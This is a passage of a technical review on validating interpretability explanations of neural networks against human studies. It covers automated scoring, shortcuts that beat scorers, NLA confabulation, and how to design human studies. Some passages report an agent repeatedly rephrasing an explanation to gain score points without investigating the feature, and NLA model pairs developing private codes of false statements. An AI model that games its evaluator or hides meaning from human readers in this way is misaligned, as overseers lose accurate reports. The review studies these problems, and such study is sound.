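A sample only represents the list it came from. The features in *C²R* all came from layer 12 of one model, so testing another 3,000 from that layer would give a very precise average for layer 12 but no evidence about layer 20. The researchers could fix this by drawing features from every layer, since the other layers already exist and would take little extra work to include.

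Other gaps need a new study. People's scores with SAE labels cannot show how well they would do with the paragraphs written by a natural language autoencoder, because the two methods give people different information. Results from crowd workers, however large the sample, cannot show how well a safety auditor would do, because auditors know more and have harder questions to answer. Any conclusion about the untested method or group depends on an argument that it resembles the tested one, and adding more units to the old study would not strengthen that argument.

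Zimmermann and colleagues could not test the largest vision model of the time because its developers had not released its weights, the numbers set during training. Any outside group that wants to test explanations of a company's private models faces the same problem.

One could draw ten methods at random from a list of all those published and test each on people. This would estimate how well the average method works, which might interest someone who funds research, but it would be little help to an engineer deciding whether to trust one particular method.

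The seven methods for language models from the last section could each be tested with three kinds of reader: lay people, interpretability researchers and auditors. That makes 21 combinations, before counting different models or layers. The small test in *C²R*, which had three participants from a university, covers at most one. Checking the methods with open grades may cover a few more, but for the rest someone will have to recruit readers and run the test.

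## Deciding when an automated score can stand in for people

Researchers use automated scores mainly because recruiting readers is slow and expensive. The 2023 comparison of nine vision networks cost about $12,000 and covered only a small sample of units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, estimate that testing every unit of 835 networks in the same way would cost more than a billion dollars. For language models, EleutherAI estimates that automatically interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features costs $1,300 with an open model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A program also treats every unit the same way, and other teams can repeat the measurement unless the company that provides the scoring model withdraws it.

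An automated score is useful here only if it measures what people get from an explanation. Before relying on a score, a researcher should find out whether anyone has checked it against people on the same kind of explanation. The best score for exemplars in vision models has passed such a check. The evidence for scores of written labels is mixed, and nobody seems to have checked a score for the text that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce.

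### Replacing the person in the two-photograph task

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) gives the two-photograph task to a program called DreamSim, which rates how similar two images are. Its developers tuned it to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike. For each unit, the MIS uses a set of strongly activating images, E⁺, and a set of weakly activating ones, E⁻. It also needs two new photographs, q⁺ and q⁻, of which q⁺ activates the unit more. The calculation has four steps:

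1. Find the average similarity s(q, E) of each new photograph to each set.
2. For each photograph, subtract one average from the other: Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
3. Turn the difference between the photographs into a probability of choosing correctly: p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]).
4. Repeat this with 20 pairs of photographs and average p.

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and α controls how quickly p moves away from 0.5 as the difference grows. Suppose a unit responds to feathers. A new photograph of a parrot has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the others, so its Δ is 0.3. A photograph of a truck has average similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, so its Δ is −0.05. The parrot's Δ is higher, so p is above 0.5.

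Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the MIS with the existing human results from the nine networks, after using 5% of the units to set α. The correlation with people's scores was 0.80 across individual units. Even a perfect score would have reached only about 0.82, because each unit's human result is based on about 30 answers and is noisy. The correlation was 0.98 across network averages.

They then used the MIS to make predictions about untested units. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation on the new data was 0.85. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation on old data, because the team made its predictions before seeing any answers.

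With this support, the team scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, more networks than a study with human participants could have covered. GoogLeNet scored as the most interpretable, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

However, the check mostly concerned exemplars, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that other kinds of explanation may need different settings. The units were ordinary neurons and channels, so the check does not directly cover dictionary features. The MIS also predicts people's accuracy rather than how much they gained from the explanation, so a unit can score well on questions that people could have answered even with uninformative images.

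*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) extends the approach to new tasks. One uses DreamSim and a similar program, LPIPS, to find the odd one out in a set of images. If the images that most activate a unit look alike, an image from elsewhere should stand out. A second task measures how different the units in a set are from each other, to estimate how many distinct patterns they cover. This could reveal a dictionary whose features are all easy to understand but mostly duplicate each other.

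AutoPsych uses the same similarity program as the MIS, which Klindt also worked on, but the MIS's check against people does not automatically apply to AutoPsych. AutoPsych uses different tasks, finding an odd image and predicting a unit's response, and its conference abstract gives no comparison with people on either. Issa and colleagues also propose using the framework for text and biological data. A program that has learned which photographs look alike would be no use there, so each application would need another similarity measure and another check against people.

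The earlier *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) openly makes the same kind of extrapolation. Human results existed only for single neurons, so the researchers used simulated participants to score other directions in the activations.

### Detection and fuzzing

Two scores are common for the written labels of SAE features. In detection, a language model reads the label and a set of passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some words in each passage have marks, and the model decides whether the marked words fit the label. The usual summary is:

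balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

Answering "yes" every time would therefore score 50%, however many of the passages are active. Here is an invented detection test for the label "words for round shapes":

| Passage | Is the feature active? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| a circular window over the door | Yes | Yes |
| two cylindrical tanks | Yes | Yes |
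| a bowl with a round rim | Yes | Yes |
| the second round of talks | Yes | No |
| a ball rolled under the car | No | Yes |
| the bank closed early | No | No |

The model accepts three of the four active passages (75%) and rejects one of the two inactive ones (50%), so the label scores 62.5%, the average of the two. The error on "round of talks" shows that the label is too narrow, since the feature responds to "round" in other senses. The error on the ball might disappear in fuzzing. If the mark fell on "under", the model could reject the passage because the marked word has nothing to do with round shapes. Unlike detection, fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right words and not just the right passages.

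*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes fuzzing and detection as alternatives that take less computation than predicting the activation on every word. It also compares them with human scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for a score that takes even less computation and is based on how similar the label and the passages are in overall meaning.

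Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, point out that the people in that earlier work did not do exactly the same task as the models. They removed the label altogether and found closer agreement between people and models. Both saw five passages, four of which activated a feature to a similar degree, and had to find the fifth. On 56 features of a small language model, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The correlation between their accuracy and Claude Sonnet 3.5's was 0.84. The participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so these results are little evidence of how readers without their training would do.

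The correlation also depended on the judge. It was 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and 0.48 with a small program that compares the overall meaning of passages. A team that switches to a cheaper judge therefore cannot cite the result obtained with Claude. Because nobody in this experiment read a label, the result applies to text exemplars, not to written explanations.

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap in its comparison of people with GPT-5-mini. It reports that the three people in its 30-feature test matched GPT-5-mini's predictions 97.3% of the time, and that the average correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74. However, each person predicted from their own one-sentence summary of the exemplars, while GPT-5-mini predicted from a summary written by a language model. The comparison suggests that people and models can both find the pattern in these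 exemplars, but it did not test whether people can use the model's labels.

The correlation is the more useful of the two figures because it shows whether the same features are hard for the model and for people. It was 0.63 for one participant and 0.86 for another. With only 30 features, the average of 0.74 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

Automated scores don't consistently overestimate or underestimate how well people do. Paulo and Belrose found that people usually did better than Claude, which would make the automated score a cautious estimate. But in the bird study, Gemma predicted activations better than people did. Chiaburu and colleagues add that averages hide large differences between readers. On six images where the unit was inactive, Gemma correctly predicted this for four, while 7 of the 16 participants were right about all or almost all of them.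 Those seven had written more detailed descriptions earlier in the study.

Some teams check their scores only against people's opinions. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers rated how plausible the explanations were without seeing the automated scores. They agreed closely, so their ratings are a reliable measure of plausibility, and a score validated on them would predict plausibility. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two language models rate images for 100 random SAE features. Of the three methods compared, all six raters gave the same one the highest average rating. A model that picked the top method at random would have agreed with the people a third of the time.

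Expert-written explanations are no safer as an answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked a component of a small language model that published work had described as attending to the previous word. The component gave that word the most weight in only 42% of 150 new passages. They also found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorized published findings on at least one task, so a system that agrees with the experts may not have worked out the explanation itself.

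### High scores without the explanation

A good score is supposed to show that the label helped the model answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this by looking for simple rules that score well without using the label.

The clearest case comes from fuzzing tests of GPT-2 features stored on Neuronpedia. In the active passages, the software marks only words whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In the inactive passages, it marks as many words as the average number of active words, including weakly active ones. Inactive passages therefore get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

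Chen classified passages by this count alone. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9% on 500 randomly chosen features, compared with 83.8% for language models given the labels. However, it required knowing in advance how many marks the inactive passages had. A version that used only the marks visible in each test reached 90.2% on another 500 features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

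The language models may not have used this pattern. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had similar marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but Llama 3.1 70B, the only original model still available, scored about the same as before. The one published difference between dictionaries that could be rescored also remained. So the rankings in earlier papers may well be right. But a score of 84% is not in itself evidence that a label is good, because a rule that ignores the label can score higher on the same test.

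An older score, from OpenAI's work on neurons, has a related weakness. A language model predicts the activation on every word, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 on 400 neurons. OpenAI's files list the five most strongly activating passages first, and predicting high activations for those five gives a correlation of 0.23. GPT-4 did not see this order, but the comparison shows that a correlation of 0.16 means little.

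Shuffled labels are a better test because they work like a placebo. Chen cut new passages at random points to remove clues about where the activation peaks, and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual activations when it was given the real labels and 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones, so nearly all of the score depended on having the right label.

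Researchers can apply the same idea to the network instead of the label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models. The score may still reflect how well people would do, because a random network can respond consistently to particular words, and a reader might predict those responses easily. But the result means that a high average score is no evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

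### Labels that people and models judge differently

In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the labels that Delphi wrote for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. By their criteria, 19 of the 50 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of a feature that seemed to be mainly about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of those last three used 89 words to list days and times when 14 would have been enough. Fatigue would probably stop a person from applying an 89-word label to hundreds of passages, as a language model can.

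The judgments were the researchers' own, and 50 features give a margin of error of about 13 points. The more surprising result came when interpretability experts wrote their own explanations, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and to change the features' activations. On the 27 features with explanations of every kind, the experts' explanations scored far lower than Delphi's:

| Explanation written by | Detection | Fuzzing |
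|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| An agent that could run experiments | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' explanations were better but the scorer could not handle the qualifications in them. For one feature, Delphi's label was "the phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", but scored 59%. This supports their view, because both explanations include "so far" and a careful reader should have recognized passages containing that phrase with either one.

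The experts may instead have described rare cases so thoroughly that their explanations were harder to use. If so, ordinary readers might struggle with them too, and the score would be right. Asking people to predict activations from both sets of explanations would settle the matter, but nobody has done this. The results so far show that experts and the score disagree, but not which of them better predicts what helps a reader.

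In either case, optimizing explanations for the score is risky. The agent had tools for finding out how a feature affects the model's output, but it rarely used them because the scorer did not reward explanations of those effects. In one run it tried 45 rephrasings of an explanation to gain two points, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

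A label can also fit every passage in the test and still fail on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often a feature activates on newly written passages that should activate it. It identifies eight features with automated scores above 0.9 that none of the new passages activated, although the way the passages began may explain three of the failures. It also found features with low automated scores that activated reliably on the new passages and looked easy to interpret.

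### Interpretability scores and steering

People often want to understand a feature in order to use it, for example to change what a model writes. This is called steering. A program adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the model's activation x as the model writes:

x_new = x + αmd

Here m is a typical scale for the feature, such as its highest activation, and α sets the strength. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and checked whether the more interpretable SAEs were also better for steering. They measured interpretability with a form of detection, and steering by having a language model judge whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent.

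The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This statistic compares every possible pair of SAEs:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

Without ties, a value of 0.30 means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in 65% of pairs. Choosing between two SAEs by interpretability score is therefore better than tossing a coin, but would still be wrong about a third of the time. When the team selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved considerably and the correlation fell to about zero.

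The study shows that a team interested in steering should measure steering directly. This would take little extra effort, since neither score needs participants. But because both scores came from language models, the study did not measure whether people's understanding of a feature helps them steer.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

NLAs have their own score, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

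If the verbalizer wrote "a café in Paris" whenever an activation came from a legal contract, the reconstructor would learn what the phrase stands for and rebuild the activation well. The score would be high, but the text would mislead anyone who read it.

The developers' writing penalty and paraphrasing test make such an extreme case unlikely. But the argument also holds in a weaker case, where the text is right about the general subject and wrong about the details. Experiments in 2026 found this weaker problem in a released NLA, and real codes in an artificial setting.

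Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Still, the reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so most of that score apparently came from the gist of the text, and a false name or number usually doesn't lower it.

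Dingeto also trained small NLAs on texts made from templates, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the two models developed private codes, false statements that the reconstruction relied on. A separately trained replacement reconstructor exposed these codes because it could use the true claims but made little use of the false ones. Anyone with a second reconstructor can apply the same check to a full-sized NLA.

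Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how accuracy changes during training. They trained NLAs for three open models and had a language model compare each claim with the source text. An index that combined unsupported claims with writing faults rose as the FVE rose. The original developers had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the two studies disagree on whether the problem grows, but better reconstruction eliminated it in neither study.

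In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims in explanations had no support in the source text or contradicted it. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a Qwen NLA's explanation gave three other names. Yet a language model that read only the explanations could pick a text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore be very useful to a model choosing between fixed options, even when most of what a person would read in it is unsupported.

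An unsupported claim can be true, as the rabbit example showed, so the figures overstate the rate of false claims by an unknown amount. Lek and colleagues also developed a different training signal that slowed the growth of unsupported claims while keeping most of the gain in information, so the problem may come partly from how current NLAs are trained.

Reconstruction is also an unreliable guide to when training should stop. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their auditing tests over 500 rounds of training, averaging 12 runs. Results on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and at mentioning a plausible method when the model solved a math problem without writing out its steps. This is possibly because such facts contribute little to rebuilding the activation, so other details replace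 them. In the extreme, an NLA could reconstruct activations well by repeating the source text word for word, and an auditor would learn nothing new from the explanation.

The judges in these studies were also language models. The experiments are strong evidence that FVE does not measure whether an explanation is true, but they do not show which score, if any, would predict how much NLA text helps a person.

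### A rule for using scores

A score can replace people for a particular purpose if it meets two conditions. First, it must depend on the explanation. The score should be higher with the real explanation than with the best rule that ignores it, and shuffling the explanations should remove the advantage. Chen proposes essentially this standard, and a team can apply it without recruiting participants.

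Second, the score must predict how much people gain from the same kind of explanation, on randomly chosen units that were not used to tune it. That gain should be measured with a prediction task and a placebo group, because a score that matches people's opinions of explanations only supports claims about those opinions. Sixty units would be a reasonable start. With that many, an observed correlation of 0.8 would mean a true value between about 0.69 and 0.88.

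If the score is meant to compare two methods, the human test has to include both. A score can rank one method's labels correctly and still rank the wrong method higher. For example, it might put Delphi's labels in the right order but consistently overrate long labels, and so give Delphi a higher score than a method whose shorter labels people find easier to use.

Several changes void an earlier check:

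- **A new kind of explanation.** The MIS results for exemplars do not cover written labels, and results for labels of single features do not cover NLA text.
- **A new judge, or a new way of building the test.** The correlation with people fell from 0.84 to 0.64 when a smaller model did the judging, and a change in how software marks words can create a shortcut.
- **A different model under study.** A smaller check may be enough if the explanations look much the same, but the MIS earned more trust here than most scores because its check covered nine networks.
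- **Different readers or a different job.** Agreement with the researchers who built a test does not show that the score works for crowd workers or auditors.
- **Training or selecting explanations to raise the score.** The old correlation came from explanations that nobody had optimized in this way, so people need to test some of the new ones.

A score that fails the second condition can still be useful for finding broken labels or choosing which explanations to test on people, but a paper that uses it this way should report a level 0 result. On present evidence, the MIS comes closest to meeting the rule when it is used to rank the neurons and channels of image networks by how well people can use their exemplars. Researchers would still have to check it against people's gain over a placebo.

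## Designing a study of visual explanations

To test a visual explanation on people, researchers have to sample units, choose a task, set up comparison groups, decide whose answers count, and account for chance in the selection of both people and units when they analyze the results. Published studies show how each step can go wrong. They also contain enough data to plan one of the missing tests, which would check whether images from a newer visualization method add anything to exemplars. Paying the participants in that test would cost about $2,000.

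### Sampling the units

How a study samples units determines what its average score describes. For their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer at random and then drew a unit from that layer. Image networks often have more units in later layers, so drawing at random from all units would mostly have picked late ones. Their method gives layers equal weight, so a unit in a small layer counts for more than a unit in a large one. Averaging over layers and averaging over units are both legitimate, but the results can differ, so a paper should state which average it reports.

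Colin and colleagues wanted to compare features that do similar work in different networks. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and, for each network, picked the three features that mattered most to its classification of that photograph. They excluded features active on more than 10% of image patches. Some features were picked for several photographs, so the number of distinct features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for a conventionally trained network. This selection method suits a comparison between networks, but it can't be used to estimate the average for a whole dictionary.

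Because SAE features partly depend on the random start of training, Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each network. Between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in the second SAE. Keeping only the matched features changed no network's score by more than 3.3 points out of 100, so unstable features probably did not distort the comparison much.

With a fixed budget, testing more units is usually better than testing each one more often. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, Colin and colleagues recalculated the average score from random subsets of the data. Averages from 30 neurons typically differed by about 1.4 points, and those from 60 by about 0.6. Averages from all 80 neurons, but with only one image and three answers per neuron, varied by 2.8 points.

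The pilot's figure for 60 neurons is too optimistic because every sample of 60 came from the same 80, so any two samples shared most of their neurons. For 60 neurons drawn from a whole network, the same data imply a typical error of about 1.3 points. The advice to test more units still holds.

### How the two-photograph task goes wrong

In the two-photograph task that Borowski and colleagues introduced, people can find the right answer by working out what a unit does not respond to. Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps using the control from the first section, which replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000.

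Sixty-two people did this version for ResNet-50 and 46 did it for ViT-B/32, with 40 questions each. If the task measured only understanding, both groups should have scored 50%.

| Network | Score with real exemplars | Score with uninformative images | Gain | Gain as a share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 56.9% |

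ResNet-50 has the higher raw score, but ViT-B/32 has the larger gain over its baseline, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. The last column, which is not in their paper, divides each gain by the distance from the baseline to 100%. The networks are level by this measure, because people starting from 60% have less room to improve.

The reversal is also within the margin of error. The two gains differ by 3.4 points, and if each of the four scores has a margin of about 2 points, the margin for this difference is about 4. The control shows that the raw ranking is unreliable, but not which network is easier to understand.

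Researchers who keep the task should therefore measure the baseline separately for each network and each kind of unit they compare. Matching the categories of the reference images removes some of the clues, and leaving out the weakly activating images removes more. Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others.

### Clicking where a feature is active

In both new tasks, participants first see an explanation of a feature, made up of a MACO image, nine exemplars and nine heatmaps. In the localizability task, they then see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is active.

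A heatmap of the new photograph determines the score. The method that makes it, RISE, hides random parts of the photograph many times and records how the activation changes. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let m be the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's average. The score s is:

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

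Suppose the feature responds to bare branches, and the new photograph shows a bird in a winter tree. The average heatmap value is higher than 70% of the pixels, so m = 0.7. One participant clicks on a twig that is hotter than 94% of the pixels:

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.90

Another clicks on the bird's wing, which is hotter than only 35% of the pixels:

s = 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.25

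On the 100-point scale used for the results, these clicks score 90 and 25. A click on a pixel with the average value scores 50, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

By the formula, random clicks average 75 − 50m, which is 40 in this example and usually isn't 50. Colin and colleagues stated in an earlier version of the paper that the average is 50, but they dropped this claim in the later version. The more concentrated the heatmap, the higher m tends to be and the lower random clicks score. The networks that scored best in the study also had the most concentrated heatmaps, so this flaw probably worked against them and does not explain why they won.

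A bigger problem is that people who don't understand a feature rarely click at random, and many would click on the main object. The instructions warned that a feature may not be about the main object, but Colin and colleagues had picked features that mattered for classifying photographs, and those will often be active on the object that gives a photograph its label. In the covering task, Zimmermann and colleagues found that a rule based only on the main object scored 63%. The localizability task needs the same check, with a group that clicks without an explanation or with an explanation of another feature. Colin and colleagues had no such group, so their scores show which features people can locate, but not how much the explanations helped.

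The heatmap is only an estimate of where the feature responds. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, and the broad order of the networks stayed the same. But both methods work by hiding parts of the image, so they could share errors. Participants had also studied nine RISE heatmaps before clicking, so they may have learned where RISE hot spots tend to appear as well as what the feature responds to.

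### Describing a feature in words

The second task measures what Colin and colleagues call semanticity (nameability in the earlier version). Participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

Two programs score the descriptions. For plausibility, CLIP converts each description into a list of numbers, and does the same for a small crop around the hottest point of each of the nine exemplars. The score is the average similarity between the description and the crops:

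plausibility = (1/9) Σ cos(description, cropᵢ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with crops for a different feature averaged 0.19. The score uses crops because a description that only names the main object can score well against a whole photograph. To measure agreement, a language program scores how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

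Both measures can be high even when a description is wrong. Plausibility uses only images that activate the feature strongly, so a description that is too broad may score nearly as high as an accurate one. For example, "plants" would fit every crop for the branch feature, although the feature is inactive on grass. Agreement is high whenever people make the same mistake, such as all describing the bird.

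CLIP is also one of the six networks in the study, so it helped score its own features. It came third on plausibility but fifth on agreement, which is measured without CLIP. This gap is consistent with CLIP giving higher scores to features like its own, though it could easily have other causes. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other programs that compare images and text. The results correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.94, so the choice of program probably affects comparisons between networks with similar scores more than those with large differences.

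A stricter score could replace CLIP with a second group of people, who would use the descriptions to predict the feature's activation on new photographs. This would require more participants, but it would penalize the description "plants" if it led people to wrongly predict a high activation on a photograph of grass.

### The study of six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues used the two tasks to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labeled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and serve as a base for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

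About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the quality checks. The analysis covers their roughly 13,400 answers. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short conference paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the clicking task, reports that 228 of the 377 did that task, about 40 for each network.

| Network | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
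|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, the conventional network of the same size as the foundation models, scored higher than all four of them on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Guessing could explain part of its lead on localizability, because a network trained to label the main object may have more features on that object, where people who are guessing would click anyway. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because ViT-B also scored higher on the descriptions, which don't involve clicking on a new photograph.

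The smaller ViT-S scored only about half a point higher than CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability, so the study gives better evidence about ViT-B than about conventional training in general. The study also covers only the last layer of each network.

People's confidence was a poor measure of their understanding, correlating at 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. If the study had only asked people how well they understood the features, DINOv2 would have ranked first instead of last or second to last.

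Colin and colleagues also conclude that a network's interpretability is unrelated to how well it performs, but their study could easily have missed a real relationship. With six networks, only a correlation stronger than about 0.81 would be statistically significant. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing an image into its parts was −0.77, just short of that threshold.

A better-supported finding is that people did better when a network's features were active in small areas. The correlation was 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. The first figure may be inflated because both measurements used RISE heatmaps, but agreement, which is scored without heatmaps, still had a correlation of 0.82. Two sets of features can therefore differ in difficulty simply because one is more spread out, so the analysis should record how concentrated each feature is.

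### Recruiting people and excluding answers

Each participant should normally see only one kind of explanation, because someone who has seen exemplars for a unit can remember them when later shown a synthetic image for the same unit. Zimmermann and colleagues add that with separate groups, other teams can test a new method later without repeating the old conditions. This saves money, but people recruited years apart may differ, so a new study should include at least one of the old conditions as a check.

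Online participants need practice questions and a few catch trials, which are obvious questions that check whether they are paying attention. The share of data that passes these checks varies widely, and the budget has to allow for this.

| Study | Pay per person | Data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine networks | $2.79 | 57% of answers |
| Colin and colleagues, neurons and CRAFT features | $2.75 | 81% of people |
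| Colin and colleagues, six vision transformers | $2.95 | About 86% of people |
| Fel and colleagues, MACO | $1.40 | 91% of people |

The nine-network study used Amazon Mechanical Turk and the other three used Prolific, but the studies also had different rules, so the platform may not be the main reason for the gap. Zimmermann and colleagues required four correct answers on five catch trials and rejected anyone who finished in less than 135 seconds or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time. Nearly a fifth of the rejected answers were excluded only because a technical fault had let people take part twice.

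Researchers should set the rules for excluding participants before they collect data, and the rules should not depend on the answers the study will analyze. Fel and colleagues excluded people who scored significantly below chance on the main questions. If everyone in a group guessed on all 57 questions, the number in that study, removing those below the cutoff would raise the group's average by about 0.7 percentage points. That is small compared with a 10-point effect but about a third of a 2-point one.

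The checks must also be equally hard in every group. Zimmermann and colleagues could not use their normal catch trials for people who saw no reference images, because those people had no basis for answering. For them, they made trials in which the right answer was obvious from the two test images. If the checks are harder in the placebo group, only its most able members will remain, and the real explanation will look less useful than it is. A paper should report how many people each group lost and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

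### A test of one newer method

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* introduces a good candidate for the missing test, a method that produces sets of images for SAE features. In its human study, raters saw four images in a grid, described what they had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4. The raters did not know which method had made the images, which is a strength of the study. But four images can share an obvious theme that has little to do with the feature, and the raters never had to predict an activation.

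*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which presents a visualization method for diffusion models, gives a reason to test synthetic images together with exemplars. In its most striking case, SAE feature 9984, the exemplars have no visible theme, but the synthetic images repeatedly show diagonal compositions. If this is typical, synthetic images should help most where exemplars fail, though one chosen feature cannot show how often that happens.

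The test would have four groups:

| Group | What participants see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nine exemplars | The explanation to beat |
| B | Nine exemplars and four new images | Whether the new images add anything |
| C | Nine exemplars and four placebo images | Whether any extra images would do the same |
| D | Four new images | What the new images convey alone |

The placebo images come from the same method but were made for another feature, so they have the same style and quality. Groups B and C receive identical instructions.

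Everyone does a harder version of the two-photograph task, because exemplars already work well on the easy version. There are no weakly activating reference images, both test photographs come from the same ImageNet category, and the more active one is typical of the feature's strong responses rather than its maximum. If group A scores 85%, new images that correct a third of its mistakes would add only 5 points, compared with about 8 if group A scores 75%. Researchers can use a pilot to adjust the difficulty until people with exemplars score about 75%.

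The main comparison is B against A, because a researcher who already has exemplars wants to know whether making the new images is worth the trouble. The other groups help to explain the result:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| B beats both A and C | The content of the new images helps |
| B and C both beat A by the same amount | Extra images help whatever they show, perhaps because people look for longer |
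| B equals A, and C is worse than A | People use the images, but the real ones add nothing to exemplars |
| B equals A, and D is well above its baseline | The new images are informative, but exemplars already convey the same information |

Comparing only groups B and C would be misleading. A placebo image of a fish could persuade someone that a branch feature has to do with water, so group B might do better only because the placebo images misled group C. Group D also needs its own baseline, which could come from a small fifth group that sees only the placebo images.

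### How many people the test needs

The number of people depends on how much their scores vary within a group. In the comparison of neurons with CRAFT features, Colin and colleagues had about 65 people in each group and reported 95% margins of 1.4 to 1.6 points. Working backwards gives a spread between participants of:

σ = 1.5 × √65 / 1.96 ≈ 6 points

This is about as low as the spread can be. Even if everyone had the same ability, luck on 40 questions would produce a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 6.3 points, at an average score of 80%. The published margins therefore imply almost no real differences between people, though such differences surely exist. Luck produces a larger spread when there are fewer questions, about 11 points with the 18 questions per person in the covering task.

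For two groups of equal size, the number of people per group needed to detect a difference of δ points is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at the usual 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study would detect a real difference of δ four times out of five.

| Spread between participants | People per group to detect 5 points | People per group to detect 2 points |
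|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 23 | 142 |
| 8 points | 41 | 251 |
| 10 points | 63 | 392 |

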